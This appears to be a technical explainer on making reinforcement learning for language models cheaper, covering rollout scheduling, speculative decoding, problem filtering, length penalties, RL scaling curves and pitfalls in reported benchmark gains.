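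Training chips can still be idle when generation and training overlap. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming tasks with rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens. They used 192 chips for generation and 64 for training. The training software could process 2.75 rollouts per second but received only 1.95, so it should have been idle about 29% of the time, close to the 30% they measured. In a run with another model, GLM-5, they used 128 chips for each task, and the training chips were idle 74% of the time. On average, 55% of that run's problems had no failed rollouts, so much of what the generating chips produced had no training value.

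### Resuming or dropping unfinished rollouts

Partial rollouts shorten the wait for the longest attempts by pausing unfinished ones, saving their text and continuing them in a later step. According to Gholipour and colleagues' survey, this made it practical to train Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 with 128,000 tokens of context. A related method, APRIL, starts more rollouts than it needs, trains once enough have finished and carries the rest over. It raised throughput by an average of 22.5%, and by up to 44%, on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

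A resumed rollout mixes text from several policies. In agent tasks, it also continues in the environment as the older policy left it. Chen and colleagues describe a policy that resumes a programming task among half-finished edits it might never have made. They suspect that this contributed to one run's low success rate but did not test it separately.

Dropping unfinished rollouts is simpler, but it favours short answers. Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a problem, eight with a short method and eight with a long one. Two of the short attempts and four of the long ones succeed. If the software drops six of the long attempts, including three successes, the long method makes up a fifth of the training data instead of half, which leaves much less evidence that it works better. In the Qwen3 run with 192 generating chips, Chen and colleagues' system started extra rollouts and discarded 60%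 of them because they were unfinished when the batch filled up or had failed with an error.

### Scheduling by length

*SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps long rollouts but trains on the short ones first. It gives the generating program more problems than the program can handle at once and stops generation when enough rollouts have finished. It then either restarts the unfinished rollouts with the updated policy or resumes them from where they stopped. It loads no new problems until it has used all the current ones, so that long rollouts aren't postponed forever.

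This scheduling cut the share of generation time lost to idle chips from 74% to less than 6%. An 8-billion-parameter model reached the same score on logic puzzles with 41% fewer samples. But each batch now contains answers of similar length, and longer answers tend to come from harder problems. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a useful progression from easy to hard. Grouping answers by length also changes any advantage that the software computes from a batch average, so the better scores don't come from scheduling alone.

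*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when an asynchronous system sorts an entire dataset by expected length, the short batches at the start fill the queue faster than training can empty it, and the long batches later leave it empty. The remedy is to put answers of similar length in the same small batch, then mix short and long batches. RollPacker, one of the systems in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), instead saves long responses for designated rounds.

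### TAILROLL

Even a perfect schedule can't make the longest rollout finish sooner. In *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a scheduler that knew the length of every answer in advance changed generation time by only 0.2%. Asynchronous training increased idle time on the same workload. The generating chips were idle 17.1% of the time in synchronous training, 22.0% when rollouts could be one step old and 26.5% when they could be two steps old.

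TAILROLL moves unfinished rollouts from busy groups of chips to free ones while the model is still writing. This speeds up the rollouts left behind, because a group writes each rollout faster when it handles fewer at once. The new group has to reread the text so far, but reading is about ten times as fast per token as writing. TAILROLL can also stop one of the longest rollouts once at least three others from the same problem have finished, and the stopped text is left out of the update.

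The largest saving came with Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics with a cap of 16,000 tokens. Generation time per step fell by 33.9%, from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds. The whole step took only 22.0% less time because TAILROLL doesn't speed up training. However, the fastest group of chips in the TAILROLL run was 1.6 times as fast as the slowest, above the limit of 1.3 that the researchers had set for a fair comparison. At a cap of 8,000 tokens, where the speeds were more even, generation time fell by 23.6%.

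The method helped much less in seven of the ten configurations. It saved 4% of generation time or less in these, and in three of them it made generation slightly slower. In the 8,000-token setting, the method usually stopped at most 5% of the largest number of rollouts running at once. Doubling that limit to 10% made generation 9.3% slower than with no intervention and lowered the final reward from 0.779 to 0.758. Gholipour and colleagues did not establish why, but the policy may need to learn from the longest attempts.

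### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses a cheap source of guesses, called a draft, to propose several tokens, which the policy then checks in a single pass. Let π(*a*) be the policy's probability for a token and *q*(*a*) the draft's. The software accepts the proposed token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\right)$$

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, π − *q*) and discards the rest of the proposal.

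Suppose the draft gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. When the draft proposes the first token, the software accepts it three quarters of the time, so the first token appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The software always accepts the second token and also uses it to replace the first whenever it rejects the first, so the second appears with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. These probabilities match the policy's exactly, so a poor draft slows generation without changing the output probabilities.

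The gain for the whole training step has a limit:

$$\text{speed-up}\le\frac{1}{R/\alpha+(1-R)}$$

where *R* is the share of the step spent on generation and α is the average number of tokens obtained per check. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tested this on two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, a base model and one that already reasoned. With the base model, generation took 66% of the step and each check gave 3.32 tokens, so the limit was 1.86. The actual speed-up was 1.41, because drafting and checking take time too. For the reasoning model it was 1.35. Scores on AIME 2024 developed in the same way with and without the draft.

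The table shows generation speed with each draft, relative to ordinary generation. The first four drafts use a small added network called EAGLE-3, and the last uses text matching.

| Draft | Base model, tokens per check | Base model, speed | Reasoning model, tokens per check | Reasoning model, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens ahead, trained on mathematics | 3.32 | 1.77× | 2.77 | 1.53× |
| 3 tokens ahead, trained on chat | 2.88 | 1.51× | 2.40 | 1.19× |
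| 5 tokens ahead, trained on mathematics | 4.35 | 1.44× | 3.23 | 0.84× |
| 7 tokens ahead, trained on mathematics | 5.06 | 1.21× | 3.48 | 0.71× |
| text matching | 2.47 | 0.7× | 2.05 | 0.5× |

Longer drafts gave more tokens per check but slowed generation. Checking a draft adds little time only when the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, point out that they often have none at the start of a batch, when many rollouts are in progress. Their software turns on speculative decoding only after enough rollouts have finished, so it mainly speeds up the longest ones.

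A draft also has to keep matching a policy that changes at every update. Iso and colleagues retrained their drafts during the run. On the base model, this raised the speed-up from the chat-trained draft from 1.51× to 1.63× but hardly changed the speed-up from the mathematics-trained draft. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by making a new 4-bit copy of the policy at each training step and using it as the draft. This cut generation time by up to 24.2% and total time by up to 15.6%. The copy agreed with the policy more often as entropy fell, because rounding rarely changes which token is chosen when one is much more likely than the rest.

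*SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes drafts from earlier rollouts of the same problem, so it needs no extra model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, generation time per step fell from 31.8 to 15.4 seconds, and total step time fell from 42.9 to 26.2 seconds. The savings were smaller with DAPO, with total step time falling from 81.7 to 68.7 seconds. The method works best when training returns to the same problems, since a new problem has no earlier rollouts to copy from.

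### Generating in lower precision

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the weight data a chip reads for each token. If reading the weights takes all the time, generation can become at most twice as fast. An 8-bit KV cache also lets twice as many rollouts fit in the same memory. Chen and colleagues call 8-bit generation with 16-bit training a common setup and use it in three of their four experiments.

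Generating text in low precision increases the mismatch between the generating and training software. Developers can correct for this with importance ratios or use 8-bit arithmetic in training too, as Gholipour and colleagues' survey describes for Jet-RL. Microsoft gave up the extra speed to keep MAI-Thinking-1's training stable. Kim and colleagues' 4-bit draft saves less than generating everything in low precision, but it doesn't add to the mismatch, because the full-precision policy still determines which tokens to keep.

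### Filtering problems before a full group

Microsoft AI avoids many useless rollouts by filtering in two stages. The first stage requires 1 to 12 correct answers in the first 16 attempts (5% to 80%), and the second requires 13 to 102 in the group of 128 (10% to 80%).

The table shows how this works out for problems of different difficulty, assuming independent attempts and 128 new rollouts in the second stage.

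| True success rate | Chance of passing the first test | Chance that training uses the problem | Average rollouts generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | almost zero | 18 |
| 1% | 15% | almost zero | 35 |
| 5% | 56% | less than 1% | 88 |
| 10% | 81% | about 42% | 120 |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 143 |
| 90% | 7% | almost zero | 25 |

A problem that the policy always or never solves takes 16 rollouts instead of 128. If half the problems are like that and the policy solves each of the others 50% of the time, the average per problem falls from 128 rollouts to 79.

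With this filter, the policy can't learn directly from the hardest problems. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 128 answers has a 72% chance of containing at least one correct answer. A single correct answer would have an advantage of √127, or about 11.3, which would strongly reinforce a solution the policy rarely finds. Microsoft's filter rejects that group, so the policy first has to improve on easier problems until it solves this one about one time in ten.

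The loss from filtering out rare successes may be smaller than it seems, since replaying them did not help in Chen, He and Zhao's experiments. Strict filters also reduce the influence of lucky guesses. But some rare successes are real discoveries, and a filter based only on success rates can't distinguish them from lucky guesses.

Other methods predict which problems will be useful without any test rollouts. GRESO, for example, bases its predictions on each problem's past rewards. According to the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, it made generation 2.4 times as fast and cut the number of rollouts by a factor of up to 3.35, while the average score was 61.5, versus 61.3 without it. Such predictions go out of date as the policy changes. If a developer permanently removes a problem because the policy always solves it, nobody will notice if the policy later loses the ability to solve it.

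### Raising the length cap in stages

Early in training, a weak policy wastes many tokens on failed attempts, so Microsoft first capped MAI-Thinking-1's rollouts at 8,000 tokens and raised the cap to 128,000 in stages. Shorter rollouts also take less compute per token.

DeepScaleR's developers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a length limit of 8,000 tokens, then raised it to 16,000 and finally 24,000. Gholipour and colleagues report that the training took about 3,800 hours on A100 chips, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at the full length throughout. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. Because the 70,000-hour figure is only an estimate, it doesn't show whether a full-length run would have scored higher.

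A cap on response length changes what the policy learns. An attempt that needs 12,000 tokens to reach a correct answer gets no reward under an 8,000-token cap, so training discourages the method it used. The later training stages have to bring such methods back.

### A length penalty that depends on difficulty

Microsoft also subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\text{penalty}=w\,\rho_q\,\frac{|y|}{\ell_{\max}}$$

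where *w* is 0.25, ρ is the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, |*y*| is the response's length and ℓ_max is the current cap. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the penalties are:

| Success rate | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

On the easier problem, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens gets a reward 0.075 higher than a correct answer of 16,000. Dividing by the reward's standard deviation of about 0.4 makes the shorter answer's advantage about 0.19 larger. Correctness still matters much more, since a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by about 2.5. On the harder problem, the same difference in length changes the advantage by only 0.03, so the policy can still try long solutions.

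The penalty applies to wrong answers too, so a short wrong answer scores better than a long one, which rewards giving up early. Scaling the penalty by the success rate keeps this incentive weak on hard problems, where persistence matters most. The penalty per token also halves each time the cap doubles, and Microsoft removed the penalty at a cap of 128,000 tokens.

### Whether shorter reasoning loses accuracy

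What a method gives up depends on which reasoning it cuts. ESPO stops a rollout when the model's own probabilities suggest that it will fail, and counts it as a failure. Gholipour and colleagues report that this saved more than 20% of the tokens and improved accuracy. The model scored 46.28% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.4% when the same share of rollouts was stopped at random. Only 2.7% of the rollouts that ESPO stopped would have succeeded.

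Preferring short chains in general works less well. When Microsoft chose rollouts for self-distillation, picking the shortest ones gave worse results than picking at random. TAILROLL's stricter limit on long rollouts also coincided with a lower reward. This may be because needless checking on easy problems can be removed with little loss, but the longest chains often come from problems that need them.

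### Carrying less context forward

A model can also write a long chain without keeping all of it in its context. *The Markovian Thinker*, a paper from 2025, divides the chain into chunks of fixed size. At the end of each chunk, the software clears the context and starts the next chunk with the problem and the last part of the previous one. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to put what it will need later into that last part.

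Suppose each chunk is 8,000 tokens long and its last 4,000 carry over to the next. A chain of 96,000 tokens then takes 23 chunks. Attention takes roughly 23 × 8,000² units of work, 16% of the 96,000² needed without chunking, and this work grows in proportion to the chain's length instead of its square. The KV cache never holds more than 8,000 tokens of reasoning, which lets many more rollouts fit in memory at once.

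The paper reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with 8,000-token chunks, 24,000 tokens in total, matched or beat one trained the ordinary way with the same total. But the chunked model loses anything it doesn't carry from one chunk to the next. This could hurt performance on a proof that returns to an early lemma, or on a program with many parts.

More efficient attention has a similar drawback. In MAI-Thinking-1, information from more than 512 tokens back has to pass through the few attention layers that cover the whole text. Developers usually have to choose such a design before pre-training. Some methods shrink the KV cache only during generation, which works with an existing model but adds another mismatch that training has to correct.

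### Why the savings don't multiply

Scheduling, partial rollouts and speculative decoding all shorten the wait for long rollouts, so each saves less time when combined with another. In Iso and colleagues' tests, speculative decoding made the reasoning model's training steps 1.35 times as fast in synchronous training but only 1.24 times as fast in asynchronous training, where most of the generation already ran in parallel with training. Their figure of up to 2.5 times for speculative decoding and asynchronous training combined comes from a simulation with a 235-billion-parameter model.

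Some of these methods also interfere with each other. Staleness can make drafts less accurate, and low-precision generation adds a numerical mismatch to the one staleness causes. Filtering changes which problems recur, so fewer earlier rollouts are available to use as drafts.

Gholipour and colleagues' survey sorts the methods into seven families, giving 21 possible pairs. Researchers had measured what one method adds to the other for only two of these pairs. The survey covers 80 methods. Papers report only faster execution for 50 of them, only a reduction in the rollouts or training needed for 17, and both for 12. It is therefore unknown how much most of the methods lower the total cost of reaching a given score.

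## How much improvement more RL compute buys

Some developers now use more GPU-hours for reinforcement learning (RL) than for pre-training. Measured training curves show large gains from RL, although the gains shrink as a run approaches a ceiling. These gains come despite an information-theoretic argument that suggests a model can learn very little from each GPU-hour of RL.

### At most one bit per rollout

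The philosopher Toby Ord made the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail reward is informative only if the result was uncertain. If a rollout succeeds with probability *p*, its result carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, the maximum, and 0.34 bits at one in 16. Spread over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, it comes to 0.0001 and 0.000034 bits per token.

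In pre-training, the model learns the correct next token at every position. Ord estimates that this provides at most 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. At 3 bits per token, pre-training provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning at a 50% success rate, and about 90,000 times as much at a success rate of one in 16. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions.

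Ord expects this to limit the range of things models learn more than how well they learn each one. Reinforcement learning produced superhuman players of Go and Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training, by contrast, gave language models many skills that nobody had aimed for. Ord predicts that as developers shift towards reinforcement learning, models will improve at the tasks they train on and show fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

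One reply, which Ord acknowledges, is that some bits are worth more than others. Many of the bits in pre-training concern details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. At 3 bits per token, the pre-training text of R1-Zero's base model provided about 44 trillion bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts then provided at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were right, yet this was enough to raise its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

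Another reply is that the model generates the rollouts itself, so the information is about choices it actually makes. Developers can also pick problems that the model solves only some of the time. Microsoft AI trains only on problems with success rates between 10% and 80%, where each result provides between 0.47 and 1 bit. Finer feedback can also raise the limit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial-credit score.

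Models have made large gains since Ord wrote in October 2025. But most of the published gains are in mathematics and programming, which developers train for directly, so they provide little evidence for or against his prediction about breadth.

### Curves with a ceiling

Pre-training has well-tested scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training text. As Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, those for reinforcement learning are messier, and researchers usually fit a separate curve to each run.

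Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such curves. They trained mainly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. Every 100 steps, they measured its success rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

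$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the initial success rate, *C* is the compute spent so far, and *A* is the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The table uses *B* = 1.7, the value for the team's longest run.

| Compute relative to *C*_mid | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
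|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 9% | |
| one half | 24% | 15 points |
| equal | 50% | 26 points |
| twice | 76% | 26 points |
| four times | 91% | 15 points |
| eight times | 97% | 6 points |

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half, excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours, put the ceiling at 64.5% and closely predicted the second half. The method also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

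The performance ceiling depends on the training method. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% by reducing the mismatch between the generating and training software. Replacing DAPO's objective with CISPO or GSPO also raised it. Larger batches and longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short trial could have favoured the setting with the lower ceiling.

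Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs had similar performance ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they approached them. The improvements evidently overlap, perhaps because several of them address the same instability. For example, the 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the full recipe but helped Scout.

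Each ceiling applies to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe, so it doesn't limit what reinforcement learning could achieve with a better base model or harder problems.

### Why a straight line can fit the same data

Microsoft AI describes MAI-Thinking-1's progress as log-linear over many thousands of steps, which means that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. Returns therefore diminish. If each doubling adds 8 points, gaining 24 points takes 8 times as much training and gaining 48 takes 64 times as much.

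Log-linear growth and a sigmoid look alike over a limited range. In the table above, the two doublings between half and twice *C*_mid each add 26 points, so the three results lie on a straight line against the logarithm of compute. After one more doubling, the line reaches 103% of the possible gain, while the sigmoid reaches 91%.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive the straight line from the sigmoid. If *s* is the share of the possible gain that the model has already made, the slope for a tenfold increase in compute is

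$$\frac{dR}{d\log_{10}C}=B\,\ln(10)\,(A-R_0)\,s(1-s)$$

The product *s*(1 − *s*) is largest at *s* = 1/2 and changes slowly near that point, so the middle of the curve is nearly straight. When the model has made 90% of its gain, the slope has fallen to about a third of its maximum.

The predicted ceiling for Khatri and colleagues' longest run depended on the formula they used. They also fitted a power law, the usual formula for pre-training, to the same first half of the run, and it predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law predicted 74%, while the sigmoid gave 64.5% both times.

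MAI-Thinking-1's long climb in scores is consistent with a ceiling, because Microsoft kept raising the limit on rollout length and switching to newer base models. Each change could have raised the ceiling before the model reached the old one, so the climb may consist of several S-shaped curves in a row. Microsoft plots scores on AIME 2025 and hard programming problems but doesn't fit a curve with a ceiling to them. The scores must level off eventually, since they can't exceed 100% and the finished model already gets 97.0% on AIME 2025.

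### How pre-training changes the returns

Khatri and colleagues took the pre-trained model as given, but Shen and colleagues varied both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Doing this with large language models would be too expensive, so they used chess. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. The GRPO experiments used models of 20 to 680 million parameters and covered 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

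The share of puzzles solved on one attempt followed

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where *L* is the model's error after pre-training, *N* its number of parameters, *T* the number of pre-training tokens and *C*_RL the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function *f* gives the score at a fixed reference amount of compute, *C*_ref, and *g* gives the points added by each tenfold increase.

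Models with lower pre-training error scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.99 between error and score at the largest reference amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more tokens also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84. Suppose one model scores 40% at the reference amount and gains 6 points per tenfold increase, while a model with more pre-training scores 50% and gains 8. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 12 after ten times as much reinforcement learning.

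The law can also be used to estimate how to divide a compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, most of it should go to pre-training, because reinforcement learning achieves little when it starts from a weak model. As the budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% of all operations for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. But if reinforcement learning performed only an eighth as many operations per GPU-hour as pre-training, as it did for R1-Zero, that 28% would take about three quarters of the GPU-hours.

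Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They started reinforcement learning from 14 points in pre-training, between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They caution against applying the chess figures to language models, since their chess vocabulary has only 81 tokens and every move is easy to check. The law also holds only while there is room to improve. On easy puzzles, the stronger models neared their ceilings and their measured slopes shrank.

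### Ring-Zero

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model much closer in size to the leading ones. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active, without examples of reasoning written by people. For comparison, they also trained a model with 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active. The larger model reached 83.3% on AIME 2025 after 3,600 steps, and the smaller one reached 63.5% after 5,200.

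The larger model learned more from each step, but each step also took more compute. If the two models' rollouts were equally long, the larger one used about six times as many operations in total. The comparison therefore doesn't show which model improves more for the same compute. Khatri and colleagues' result for Scout is better evidence on that question because they measured the compute.

Extra compute can also bring little improvement. When the team doubled the smaller model's limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, its responses became nearly twice as long but the reward hardly improved. The model wrote more even on problems it already solved. Khatri and colleagues found that longer rollouts help only late in training, so a longer training run might have shown a larger benefit.

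The trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after this first stage. Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on the trained model's shortest correct solutions, with redundant passages removed, which raised the score to 88.1%. A second stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%. Microsoft had less success with its shortest rollouts than with random ones. Removing redundant passages may explain the difference, but Tang and colleagues didn't test random selection.

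For a smaller model, imitation can be a better use of compute than reinforcement learning, although someone must first train the expert it imitates. Fine-tuning the 104-billion-parameter model on rollouts from a trained expert gave 77.2% on AIME 2025, almost 14 points more than reinforcement learning on the same model had achieved.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, as Yue and colleagues' comparison of base and trained models suggested, more compute makes a model more reliable without extending the range of problems it can solve. Results from ProRL, another 2025 project, suggest that more compute can extend that range. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, with a drift penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement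 Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had struggled.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so a "new" ability is one that was too rare to observe before training. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024, and training that raises its success rate to 90% counts as sharpening an existing ability. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, its chance of at least one success in 1,024 is about 0.1%, and training that raises its success rate to only 1% would count as creating a new ability.

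Shen and colleagues examined this move by move in chess. If reinforcement learning sharpened all choices equally, it would raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, moves with probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3% would become about 72%, 28% and 0.2%. Uniform sharpening can't move a rare choice ahead of a common one. This model fitted the real changes only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions.

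On easy puzzles, RL training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. This helps explain why the larger models' accuracy on a single attempt rose while their chance of at least one success in 16 attempts stayed flat or fell slightly. Additional pre-training was often a better way to raise the 16-attempt success rate.

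These results refute uniform sharpening, but they are compatible with Yue's finding. A move with a 3% probability has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and is almost certain to appear in 1,024.

In Ring-Zero, a more direct test, Tang and colleagues tracked Pass@1024 (the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts) during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. They call these two phases discovery and sharpening. If they are right, Yue and ProRL describe different parts of the same process, and extra compute late in a run mainly improves reliability.

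However, the early rise might have a simpler cause. The limit on rollouts started at only 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps, so the model was also learning to write longer solutions and finish them in the required format. Tang and colleagues argue that knowledge from pre-training sets a firm limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The plateau they observed fits this view but doesn't prove it, since harder problems or a higher token limit might have started another phase of discovery.

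### How reported gains become inflated

Differences in testing can look like gains from training. Suppose a base model and its trained version each solve a problem on 30% of attempts. If the trained model gets eight attempts and the base model gets one, the trained model scores 94% and the base model 30%, although training changed nothing. Tu and colleagues retested several well-known models with equal numbers of attempts, the same prompts and the same benchmark versions, and found that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared. The published and retested AIME 2024 scores differed by 7.9 points for STILL-3-1.5B and by 6.1 points for Polaris-7B. Some of the original scores were averaged differently, so these gaps aren't due to exaggeration alone.

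Random variation is another problem, especially on small tests. AIME has 30 problems a year. If a model solves each of them half the time, the standard error of its score on a single pass through the test is about 9 percentage points. Averaging 64 passes, as Tang and colleagues did, reduces it to about 1, but doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires repeating the training, and few developers can afford to repeat a large run even once. Khatri and colleagues trained three copies of ScaleRL and concluded that differences of less than 2 points between ceilings are not meaningful.

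A poorly chosen prompt can make the base model look worse than it is. One small model solved almost no grade-school problems until its prompt included worked examples. Without those examples, training that only taught it the expected format would have appeared to produce a huge gain.

Models may also score higher because they stop declining to answer. Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

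| Models compared | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on questions both answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B and an RL-trained reasoning model | 1,136 and 103 | 12.5% and 10.0% | 0.60 and 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and an RL-trained reasoning model | 2,492 and 63 | 17.4% and 17.1% | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 480 and 81 | 27.5% and 34.6% | 0.50 and 0.32 |

All three reasoning models answered far more questions, but only R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both models answered. Reinforcement learning is not the only cause of the increase in answered questions, since Qwen models fine-tuned on R1's outputs left about as few unanswered as the ones trained with reinforcement learning.

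Contamination is harder to rule out. If the pre-training text included a benchmark's answers, reinforcement learning may raise the score by making the model better at recalling them. Tu and colleagues test for this by giving a model only part of a problem, since a model that can still produce the answer has probably memorised it. They conclude that reinforcement learning works on tasks with reliable checks, but that claims of better reasoning should remain provisional without controls for contamination. The chess experiments are among the best protected against contamination, because Shen and colleagues removed from the pre-training data every game that passed through the starting position of a puzzle used later.
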